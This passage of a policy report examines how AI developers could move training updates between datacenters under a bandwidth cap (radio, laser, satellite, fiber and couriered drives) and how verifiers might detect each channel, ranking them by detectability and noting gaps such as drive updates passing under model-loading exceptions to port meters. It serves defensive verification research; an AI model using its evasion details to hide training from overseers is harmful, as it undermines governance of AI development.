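Reinforcement learning falls in between. If the training site releases new weights every hour, a van can deliver them to a site an hour away one or two versions late, within the usual tolerance of two to five. An overnight courier would deliver them 24 versions late. The training site could release weights less often, but learning would slow down.

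### Commercial services

Cloud companies have shipped customers' data for years. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, started by asking customers to mail in their own disks. In 2015 it introduced Snowball, a rugged storage box that it sent to customers to fill and return, as Data Center Dynamics' *AWS to discontinue Snowcone Edge appliance* recounts. A later version, Snowball Edge, holds up to 210 TB and has a 10-gigabit network port, according to AWS. Filling it through that port takes about two days.

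The largest service was Snowmobile, a truck that held 100 petabytes. Data Center Dynamics' *AWS retires Snowmobile truck-based data transfer service* puts the price of a full load at about $500,000 a month. Customers also had to arrange power, cooling, parking and security, according to TechRadar's *AWS retires Snowmobile data in a lorry scheme*. Drives have improved since the truck appeared in 2016, and 407 of Micron's would now hold its full load. They would fit in eleven of Dell's servers, or about half a rack.

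AWS has since withdrawn from most of this business. It had dropped Snowmobile by March 2024, and on November 7, 2025 it closed Snowball Edge to new customers, according to AWS. It now directs new customers to DataSync, which transfers data online, or to Data Transfer Terminal, where they bring their own drives to an AWS location and upload the data.

The journalist Anirban Ghoshal reports that AWS attributed the retirements to large customers' growing preference for online transfer. That preference depends on cheap, fast fiber, so the retirements are poor evidence of what a developer would do under a cap. AWS also designed the services to bring customers' data into its own cloud, so they would have been a poor fit for synchronizing a developer's two sites, which requires only drives and a courier.

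### The Malaysia case

At least one AI developer has reportedly used couriers to get around a restriction, though the restriction was on chips. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to the Wall Street Journal report *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs by Flying Suitcases* (Huang and Lin, 2025). The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training a model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips at a Malaysian datacenter because American export controls made such chips hard to get in China.

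Some later accounts give a much larger volume. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* takes 80 TB as the capacity of each drive, for a total of 4.8 petabytes. That is almost certainly a misreading, because even in 2026 the large hard drives that Micron compared with its own product held 44 TB. If 80 TB was the total across all 60 drives, each carried about 1.3 TB, an ordinary amount for a hard drive.

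The engineers flew because they expected an online transfer to take months. If the trip took two days door to door, the effective transfer rate was 3.7 Gbps. They later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's weights. That is about the size of one payload for the reference model.

Huang and Lin rely largely on unnamed people involved in the work. A week later, Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025).

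All the training took place at the Malaysian datacenter, so the engineers never had to synchronize it with a site in China. They carried a dataset in and a model out. The company spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program before the flight, because major changes would be difficult once the drives had left the country.

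## How each channel could be noticed

A verifier could probably notice a chain of radio towers or a new fiber trench stretching hundreds of kilometers. A short laser link or a courier with a drive would be much harder to find. The verifier also has to show that the channel carries training updates, which is difficult for every channel, including fiber, because operators normally encrypt their traffic and datacenters have many lawful reasons to exchange data.

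### What encrypted traffic can reveal

Encryption hides the content of a link, but not the amount of data, its timing or its endpoints. If the reference model trains at the 4 Gbps rate, each site sends about 43 terabytes a day and receives about as much. A site that only stores backups mostly receives data, and a site that answers users' questions exchanges data with users all over the world rather than with one other datacenter. But companies also mirror databases between datacenters, sometimes in both directions, so a heavy two-way flow between two AI sites is a good reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that they are training a model together.

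Timing is also weak evidence. With H = 100, sites that exchange their whole payload at once produce a burst about every 17 minutes, but Decoupled DiLoCo's traffic has no such rhythm. Kryś and colleagues think data volume and network addresses might reveal a training run split among several cloud companies, but only if those companies share information with one another. They also expect that developers could mask the pattern.

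The number of lawful links makes the search harder still. Nobody can investigate every microwave radio in service, or every fiber that enters a datacenter. In practice, a verifier has to start with the sites where it knows or suspects there are AI chips and look for links from those sites.

### Public records

Radio is the best documented of the four channels. Bhattacherjee and colleagues reconstructed the trading networks between Chicago and New Jersey from license records. An American microwave license lists the coordinates and height of the towers, the frequencies, and its start and end dates. The researchers searched for licenses within 10 km of the Chicago exchange's datacenter and kept only fixed business links, which left 57 companies. A company with fewer than 11 licenses could not cover 1,100 km without hops of more than 100 km, so they dropped those companies, leaving 29. Their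 software then joined any two links that shared a tower, which showed that nine of the 29 companies had a complete route.

The same software can rebuild a network as it stood on any past date. National Tower Company, for example, collected licenses from 2013, completed its route, and cancelled 71 licenses in 2017 and 2018. A verifier could use these reconstructions to check whether a radio chain appeared shortly after a cap on fiber took effect.

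The method should work at least as well for AI sites if the verifier knows where they are. Even a single hop between two known sites would appear in the database with coordinates for both ends. If the verifier knows only one site, a long chain is easier to spot than a short hop, because few companies hold a series of licenses that runs hundreds of kilometers in one direction.

The gaps in these records mostly concern who is behind a link. Three of the prominent license holders, including the second- and third-fastest networks, used names that Bhattacherjee and colleagues could find little about online. If several companies file for parts of one network, the network looks like several unconnected ones. Links in bands that need no license do not appear at all. In the United States, these bands include the 60 GHz band, which is useful only for short links.

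Other countries publish less. *HFT in my backyard* (Laumonier, 2014) traces the microwave networks of high-frequency trading firms across Belgium. Laumonier, an anthropologist, found the Belgian radio regulators far from transparent but could still piece together several routes from official documents. Two documents a year apart showed that the firm Jump Trading had added a third dish to a tower in Hannut. This approach depends on honest records, which a government that was itself breaking an agreement would have little reason to publish.

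Laser links operate without a spectrum license, according to European Security & Defence's *Battlefield Potential of Laser Communications* (2022), so they have no equivalent database. A landlord or city planning office may have a record of rooftop equipment, but a verifier would have to know which building to ask about.

Satellite links fall between the other channels in how easily they could be noticed. American regulators usually license large ground stations individually, and those licenses give coordinates. Consumer terminals operate under blanket licenses that cover huge numbers of them and list no addresses.

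A new fiber route produces a lot of paperwork because the builder needs permission from landowners and local authorities along the route. Leasing existing dark fiber may produce only a private contract. Shipped drives need no permit. A commercial shipment has a waybill, and normally a customs declaration if it crosses a border, but neither would describe what the drives contain in useful detail.

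### Stray radio signals

A microwave beam is much wider than the dish that receives it. On a 50 km hop at 11 GHz with 3-meter dishes, the beam is about 550 meters across at the far end, and the receiving dish catches roughly a hundred-thousandth of the transmitted power. Much of the rest continues in a straight line as the Earth curves away beneath it, and some reaches space.

The United States used this in the Cold War. From 1968 it launched Canyon satellites into orbits close to geostationary, where they collected stray signals from the microwave chains that carried Soviet telephone calls. The Rhyolite satellites, launched from 1970, collected microwave signals and data from missile tests. Interception was valuable because many calls were unencrypted. If a modern link is encrypted, such a satellite could still reveal that a transmitter exists, roughly where it is and which way it points.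 The extent of satellite coverage today is secret, so a national intelligence agency might be confident of finding a chain where an international inspectorate would not.

Companies now sell a related service. Since 2018, the American firm HawkEye 360 has flown small groups of satellites that locate radio transmitters from low orbit. Each satellite in a group receives the same signal at a slightly different time. A difference of one microsecond means the signal travelled 300 meters farther to one satellite than to another. The company can calculate where the transmitter is by combining several such differences with the frequency shifts caused by the satellites' motion.

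These satellites are best known for finding ships' radars and GPS jammers, which spread their signals widely. A fixed microwave link is harder to find because its beam is narrow. The 11 GHz beam in the example is about 30 km wide when it reaches a satellite 550 km up and near the horizon. A satellite crosses the beam in about four seconds, and satellites in a group usually fly farther apart than the beam's width, so they would rarely all be inside it together. They could try using the weaker signals that every dish leaks to the sides. Whether that works well enough to map a whole chain is a matter of judgment, since the commercial services are not known for finding this kind of target.

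The beam is easier to detect from the ground or an aircraft, because a receiver there can get close to it. Radio regulators routinely search for transmitters this way when someone complains of interference. ANFR, the French spectrum regulator, has published accounts of 25 missions in which its agents tracked down the source of interference. An unlicensed microwave transmitter therefore has a fair chance of being noticed if it disturbs someone else's signal, but otherwise nobody will complain.

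E-band links are harder to detect from a distance than 11 GHz links. A one-degree beam is only about 50 meters wide after 3 km, and air absorbs E-band signals more strongly, especially on the path to a satellite near the horizon. But a long E-band route has many more transmitters to find.

Satellite terminals transmit upward, so other satellites can receive their signals. But millions of customers use similar terminals, so detecting one more reveals little. Fiber and drives emit no radio signal that a distant verifier could use.

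### Light scattered from a laser beam

A laser beam that is one meter wide after 10 km is much harder to intercept than a radio signal. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason for interest in laser links in *Automatic Mitigation of Dynamic Atmospheric Turbulence Using Optical Phase Conjugation*. Air molecules and floating particles still scatter a little of the light, so the beam is not completely invisible from the side.

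Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory used this scattered light to find people who point lasers at aircraft. Two sensitive cameras in different places photograph the beam's faint streak in the sky. Each image defines a plane that contains the beam, and the two planes cross along the beam's path. Software then traces this line to the ground on a terrain map to find the source, according to MIT News' *Developing sensors to defend aircraft against lasers*.

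*Aircraft laser strike geolocation system overview* (Saar, Westhoff and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that located lasers about 16 km away to within 10 meters in less than 15 seconds. Later tests near Boston's Logan airport, at 9–13 km and against brighter city light, gave similar accuracy, although some detections depended on the angle between the streak and the camera. Saar and colleagues estimate a price of $250,000–750,000 per airport.

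These measurements used green and blue lasers aimed into the sky at night, which are easier to detect than most long-distance links. Those links mostly use infrared light at 1,550 nanometers, which ordinary silicon cameras cannot detect. Air molecules also scatter it much less. This scattering falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so molecules scatter light from a 532-nanometer green laser (1,550 / 532)⁴, or about 72, times as strongly. Particles in the air reduce the gap because their scattering depends less on wavelength. A beam between rooftops may also have lit buildings behind it instead of dark sky, which would make it harder to see.

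A verifier would have more time than the airport system, because a training link runs for months, while a prankster may shine a laser for only a few seconds. If the background noise is random, adding up an hour of one-second images improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √3,600, or 60, which in principle recovers most of the 72-fold loss. Someone would still have to build a suitable camera and point it at the right part of the city. *Detection and localization of near infrared lasers from atmospheric laser scattering* describes a sensor for near-infrared lasers that was tested in a laboratory and in daylight.

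Reading the data requires much more light than noticing the beam. In *Possibility of compromising the security of free space optics communications*, Barcik and Wilfert (2022) picked up 1,550-nanometer pulses from outside a beam on a university rooftop in Brno. Their receiver was half a meter from the beam, and they had to fill the space around it with artificial fog. Reception was best when the receiver pointed almost straight along the beam and worst from the side. Fog thick enough to scatter the light well would also stop the link if it covered the whole path. Zou and Xu (2016) reach a similar conclusion in *Information Security Risks Outside the Laser Beam in Terrestrial Free-Space Optical Communication*, where their mathematical model shows a negligible risk of interception in clear air and a serious risk in poor visibility.

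Barcik and Wilfert add that a beam spreading by 1 milliradian is very hard to find without knowing where the terminals are. The beam in the earlier 10 km example spreads by a tenth of that. So for a single laser link, a verifier would probably do better to look for the terminals than for the beam.

### Towers, terminals and trenches

Long radio hops need tall towers, which are easy to see. The London Review of Books (2019) describes one just over 100 meters high on the grounds of the Chicago exchange's datacenter, well above the low buildings around it. A 500 km low-band chain would have about 11 towers, and an E-band chain of the same length would have about 168 shorter masts.

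Photographs of a tower can reveal changes. When Laumonier visited a 243-meter tower that Jump had bought at Houtem, near the French border, he saw three large dishes at the top, while press pictures from about two months earlier had shown two. The direction of a dish gives a good idea of where the next tower is. The 2012 auction of the tower had also attracted attention. Bidding rose from €255,000 to €5 million, which astonished the auctioneer.

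A photograph of a dish does not show whose data passes through it. Laumonier learned from other evidence that Jump shared its network with at least two outside companies. A developer could be one of several customers on someone else's tower chain, which might have been built years before the cap on fiber.

Laser terminals can be as small as a shoebox and, according to European Security & Defence, can work indoors through a window. An empty roof therefore doesn't prove that a building has no laser link. A long laser chain is easier to notice because it needs a row of towers or tall buildings.

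Large satellite dishes and telescope domes are easy to see from above, but a few flat consumer terminals look like those on many other roofs. An observer can't tell from either where the signal comes back down.

Fiber is most visible while crews are laying it. A 500 km trench takes months to dig and appears in satellite images. After crews fill it in, little remains on the surface except markers, access covers and a small amplifier hut every 80 km or so. Fiber on poles stays in view, but it looks like any other cable. If buried fiber already connects two sites, a developer can add capacity by changing the equipment at the ends, which no image would show.

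### What operators and suppliers know

A satellite operator knows more about its customers' links than any outside observer could. It has to know where a terminal is to point a beam at it, and it normally records how much data each account sends and when. If both sites use the same network and the data never passes through the public internet, the operator knows both endpoints of the transfer.

The volume would also stand out. Even the lowest reference rate means sending about 2.4 terabytes a day, far more than an ordinary customer uploads, and at 4 Gbps the operator's staff would have to plan for the traffic. Satellites could therefore be one of the easiest channels to check if the operator cooperates, although the content would still be encrypted. But several governments own or control satellite networks, and an operator that answers to the government under suspicion would be unlikely to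 volunteer its records.

Telephone and cable companies are in a similar position with fiber. If a developer buys a finished connection, the carrier knows its endpoints and speed and can measure the traffic. With dark fiber, the customer attaches its own equipment, so the fiber's owner knows who pays for the strands and where they end, but not how much data they carry. Carriers also usually operate in the jurisdiction of the verifier or a treaty partner, where a law could require them to report leases between AI sites.

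Equipment makers could help a verifier most with lasers. Few companies sell fast long-range terminals, so their customer lists would give the verifier a manageable number of addresses to check. Customer lists for microwave radios would be far too long to be useful on their own, and those for solid-state drives would be useless.

### Couriers and informants

Drives are the hardest channel to notice with instruments. An ordinary one-terabyte drive can hold a whole payload, and people carry such drives for many other reasons. Drives moved within one country don't go through customs. At a border, officials may find a drive and ask about it, but they can read it only if it is unencrypted or someone gives them the key.

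The two vehicles needed to connect sites an hour apart would make more than 4,000 trips in 100 days, and running them around the clock would take about nine drivers on 40-hour weeks. License plate cameras could record these repeated trips, but many delivery vans also shuttle between fixed points, so the pattern would mean little unless the verifier was already watching both sites.

People are the better source, because any driver or any technician who loads the drives could tell someone about the arrangement. The Malaysia case, the only reported one of its kind, came to light mainly because people involved in the work talked to reporters. An informant can also explain what the data was for, which no outside observation can show. Every channel has potential informants, since engineers have to install a radio or laser link and configure the training software to use it.

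One case cannot show how often couriers go unnoticed, because the cases that nobody discovers are missing from the evidence.

### Meters on the chips' own ports

Unlike all of the observations above, a meter on the network ports of the servers that hold the chips works regardless of the medium. An update has to leave one group of chips and enter another, so the meter counts it whether it travels between them by fiber, radio, laser or satellite.

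Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in a two-server prototype they published in July 2026. A 100 Gbps Ethernet link connected the servers, each of which had two NVIDIA A100 chips. A small program on each server recorded that server's traffic and sent the figures to a shared database, which raised an alert when the traffic crossed a threshold.

| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
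| Ordinary training | 2–3 GB/s, sustained |
| DiLoCo with H = 500 | Spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s, almost nothing in between |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 0.7 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 kB/s on average |
| Alert threshold | 1 MB/s |

The DiLoCo run trained a model with 8 billion weights. It cut the total data exchanged from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its spikes were still at least 150 times the threshold. Image generation came within about 30% of the threshold, so a verifier would have to adjust the threshold to a site's normal work. A second alert triggers when the total volume reaches 2 gigabytes in an hour.

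The reference model would also exceed these thresholds at the lowest rate. An exchange of 27 gigabytes every 17 minutes averages 27 MB/s.

A single meter at the edge of a large site could not tell low-communication training from inference by volume alone. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1 to users needs about 1.4 MB/s. A site with 100,000 chips doing the same work would need about 1.9 GB/s, or 16 Gbps, which is close to the 17 Gbps reference rate and four times the 4 Gbps rate. Meters around small groups of chips could tell the two apart, and a limit there would also block ordinary training inside the site. That limit would have to apply to the combined traffic through all of a group's ports.

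The operator can falsify the prototype's readings, which is still its most serious weakness. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest using security hardware to certify the readings, and mention a separate project by the company Amodo that limits traffic with dedicated network processors. Their monitor takes a reading only every 15 seconds, so it can miss a short burst. Actually limiting traffic to 1 MB/s, rather than sending an alert, would not depend on the sampling. The monitor watched only the main Ethernet port and the connections inside each server, not the separate networks that administrators use.

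The tests were also small and covered few methods. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran a basic version of DiLoCo, without the heavy compression used in Covenant-72B. They did not test reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning methods that change only a small share of the weights, and they think limits on traffic may not stop either. The prototype is good evidence that ordinary pretraining and inference look very different at the port, but weaker evidence about a developer who designs a training run around the limit.

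#### Updates that arrive on a drive

The prototype's tests did not include shipped drives. If a technician plugs a drive into a separate storage server, the update still has to cross the network to reach the chips, and 500 gigabytes is 250 times the hourly allowance. But the transfer would look much like the loading of a new model, which is also large and in one direction. Loading a model set off the alert in the inference tests, so any practical system needs an exception for it, and an update from a shipped drive could pass under that exception.

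If the drive is in the same server as the chips, the data may travel only over the server's internal connections, called PCIe, and never pass through the network port. The prototype recorded PCIe traffic, but the chips within a server also used these connections to communicate with each other, so a high reading is normal.

One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposals for model loading is to send all weights first to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. This would also help with shipped drives, but it works only if the chips' servers cannot take in data any other way, which somebody has to confirm in person.

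### Inspections and chip registries

An inspector inside a site can follow the cables from the racks. Radio, laser and satellite terminals all need a connection to the servers, so an inspector who finds an unlisted cable has a good chance of finding the terminal. Inspectors can also check that every port has a meter and compare the drives in the building with a list. Knowing which buildings to enter and having the right to enter them is harder.

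*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, distinguishes what a government can observe by itself from what it can check only with the other side's cooperation. Satellite images and intelligence work can show in broad terms what another country is doing, such as investing in chips and power. They reveal little about which computations the chips perform, so Harack and colleagues consider them of limited use for enforcing rules about training.

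Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in datacenters cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in datacenters and building a jointly checked datacenter that could analyze sensitive records without revealing them. They deliberately assume that training across many sites will work with almost no loss of efficiency. Under that assumption, verification has to cover small datacenters as well as large ones, and the medium connecting them matters little.

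A chip registry would supply the missing list of buildings. In MIRI's plan, governments would locate and begin tracking a very large share of existing AI chips on the day the agreement took effect. Inspectors could then visit the declared sites, and chips that had disappeared from the registry would be a warning sign. The United States and China, as the members of the agreement's executive council, could each also demand inspections at random or at a site they suspected. The New START nuclear arms treaty is a precedent, as it allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 on-site inspections each per year.

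MIRI expects these measures, together with whistleblower protection, to make a secret training network very unlikely to survive. Its argument relies partly on the number of sites, because an evader with tens of thousands of small ones would need technicians to visit each of them. A developer with two large sites would have far fewer to hide and fewer people moving between them. But large sites draw a lot of power and are hard to hide, so the verifier would probably know about both and could concentrate on what happens there.

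Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring are weak on their own, and that chip tracking, whistleblowing and inspections are more effective.

### Ranking the channels

This ranking runs from the easiest channel to notice to the hardest, assuming the verifier knows where at least one site is but cannot enter it. With regular inspections and trustworthy meters on the ports, radio, laser, satellite and fiber links would differ little in how easy they are to notice, and shipped drives would remain the main difficulty.

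The whole order is a judgment, because nobody has tested all the channels against the same verifier. The last column shows which parts rest on measurements or reported cases and which rest on reasoning alone.

| Channel | Noticing that it exists | Tying it to training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensed radio | Likely, from licenses and towers | Weak | Measured: outsiders mapped nine trading networks. Judgment: AI links would be as easy to find |
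| 2. New long-distance fiber | Likely during construction, less so afterward | Weak | Judgment |
| 3. Satellite | Likely if the operator cooperates, uncertain otherwise | Moderate, from records of volume, timing and endpoints | Judgment |
| 4. Laser chain over hundreds of kilometers | Fairly likely, from its many towers | Weak | Judgment |
| 5. Existing fiber, newly leased | Unlikely from outside, likely if carriers must report leases | Weak to moderate | Judgment |
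| 6. Single laser link within a city | Unlikely unless someone finds a terminal | Weak | Measured: cameras located visible lasers at 16 km, and a receiver half a meter away picked up infrared pulses in fog. Judgment: performance against a real link |
| 7. Shipped drives | Unlikely without an informant | Strong if a participant talks or officials can read a drive | One reported case, known mainly through participants. Judgment: how many others go unnoticed |
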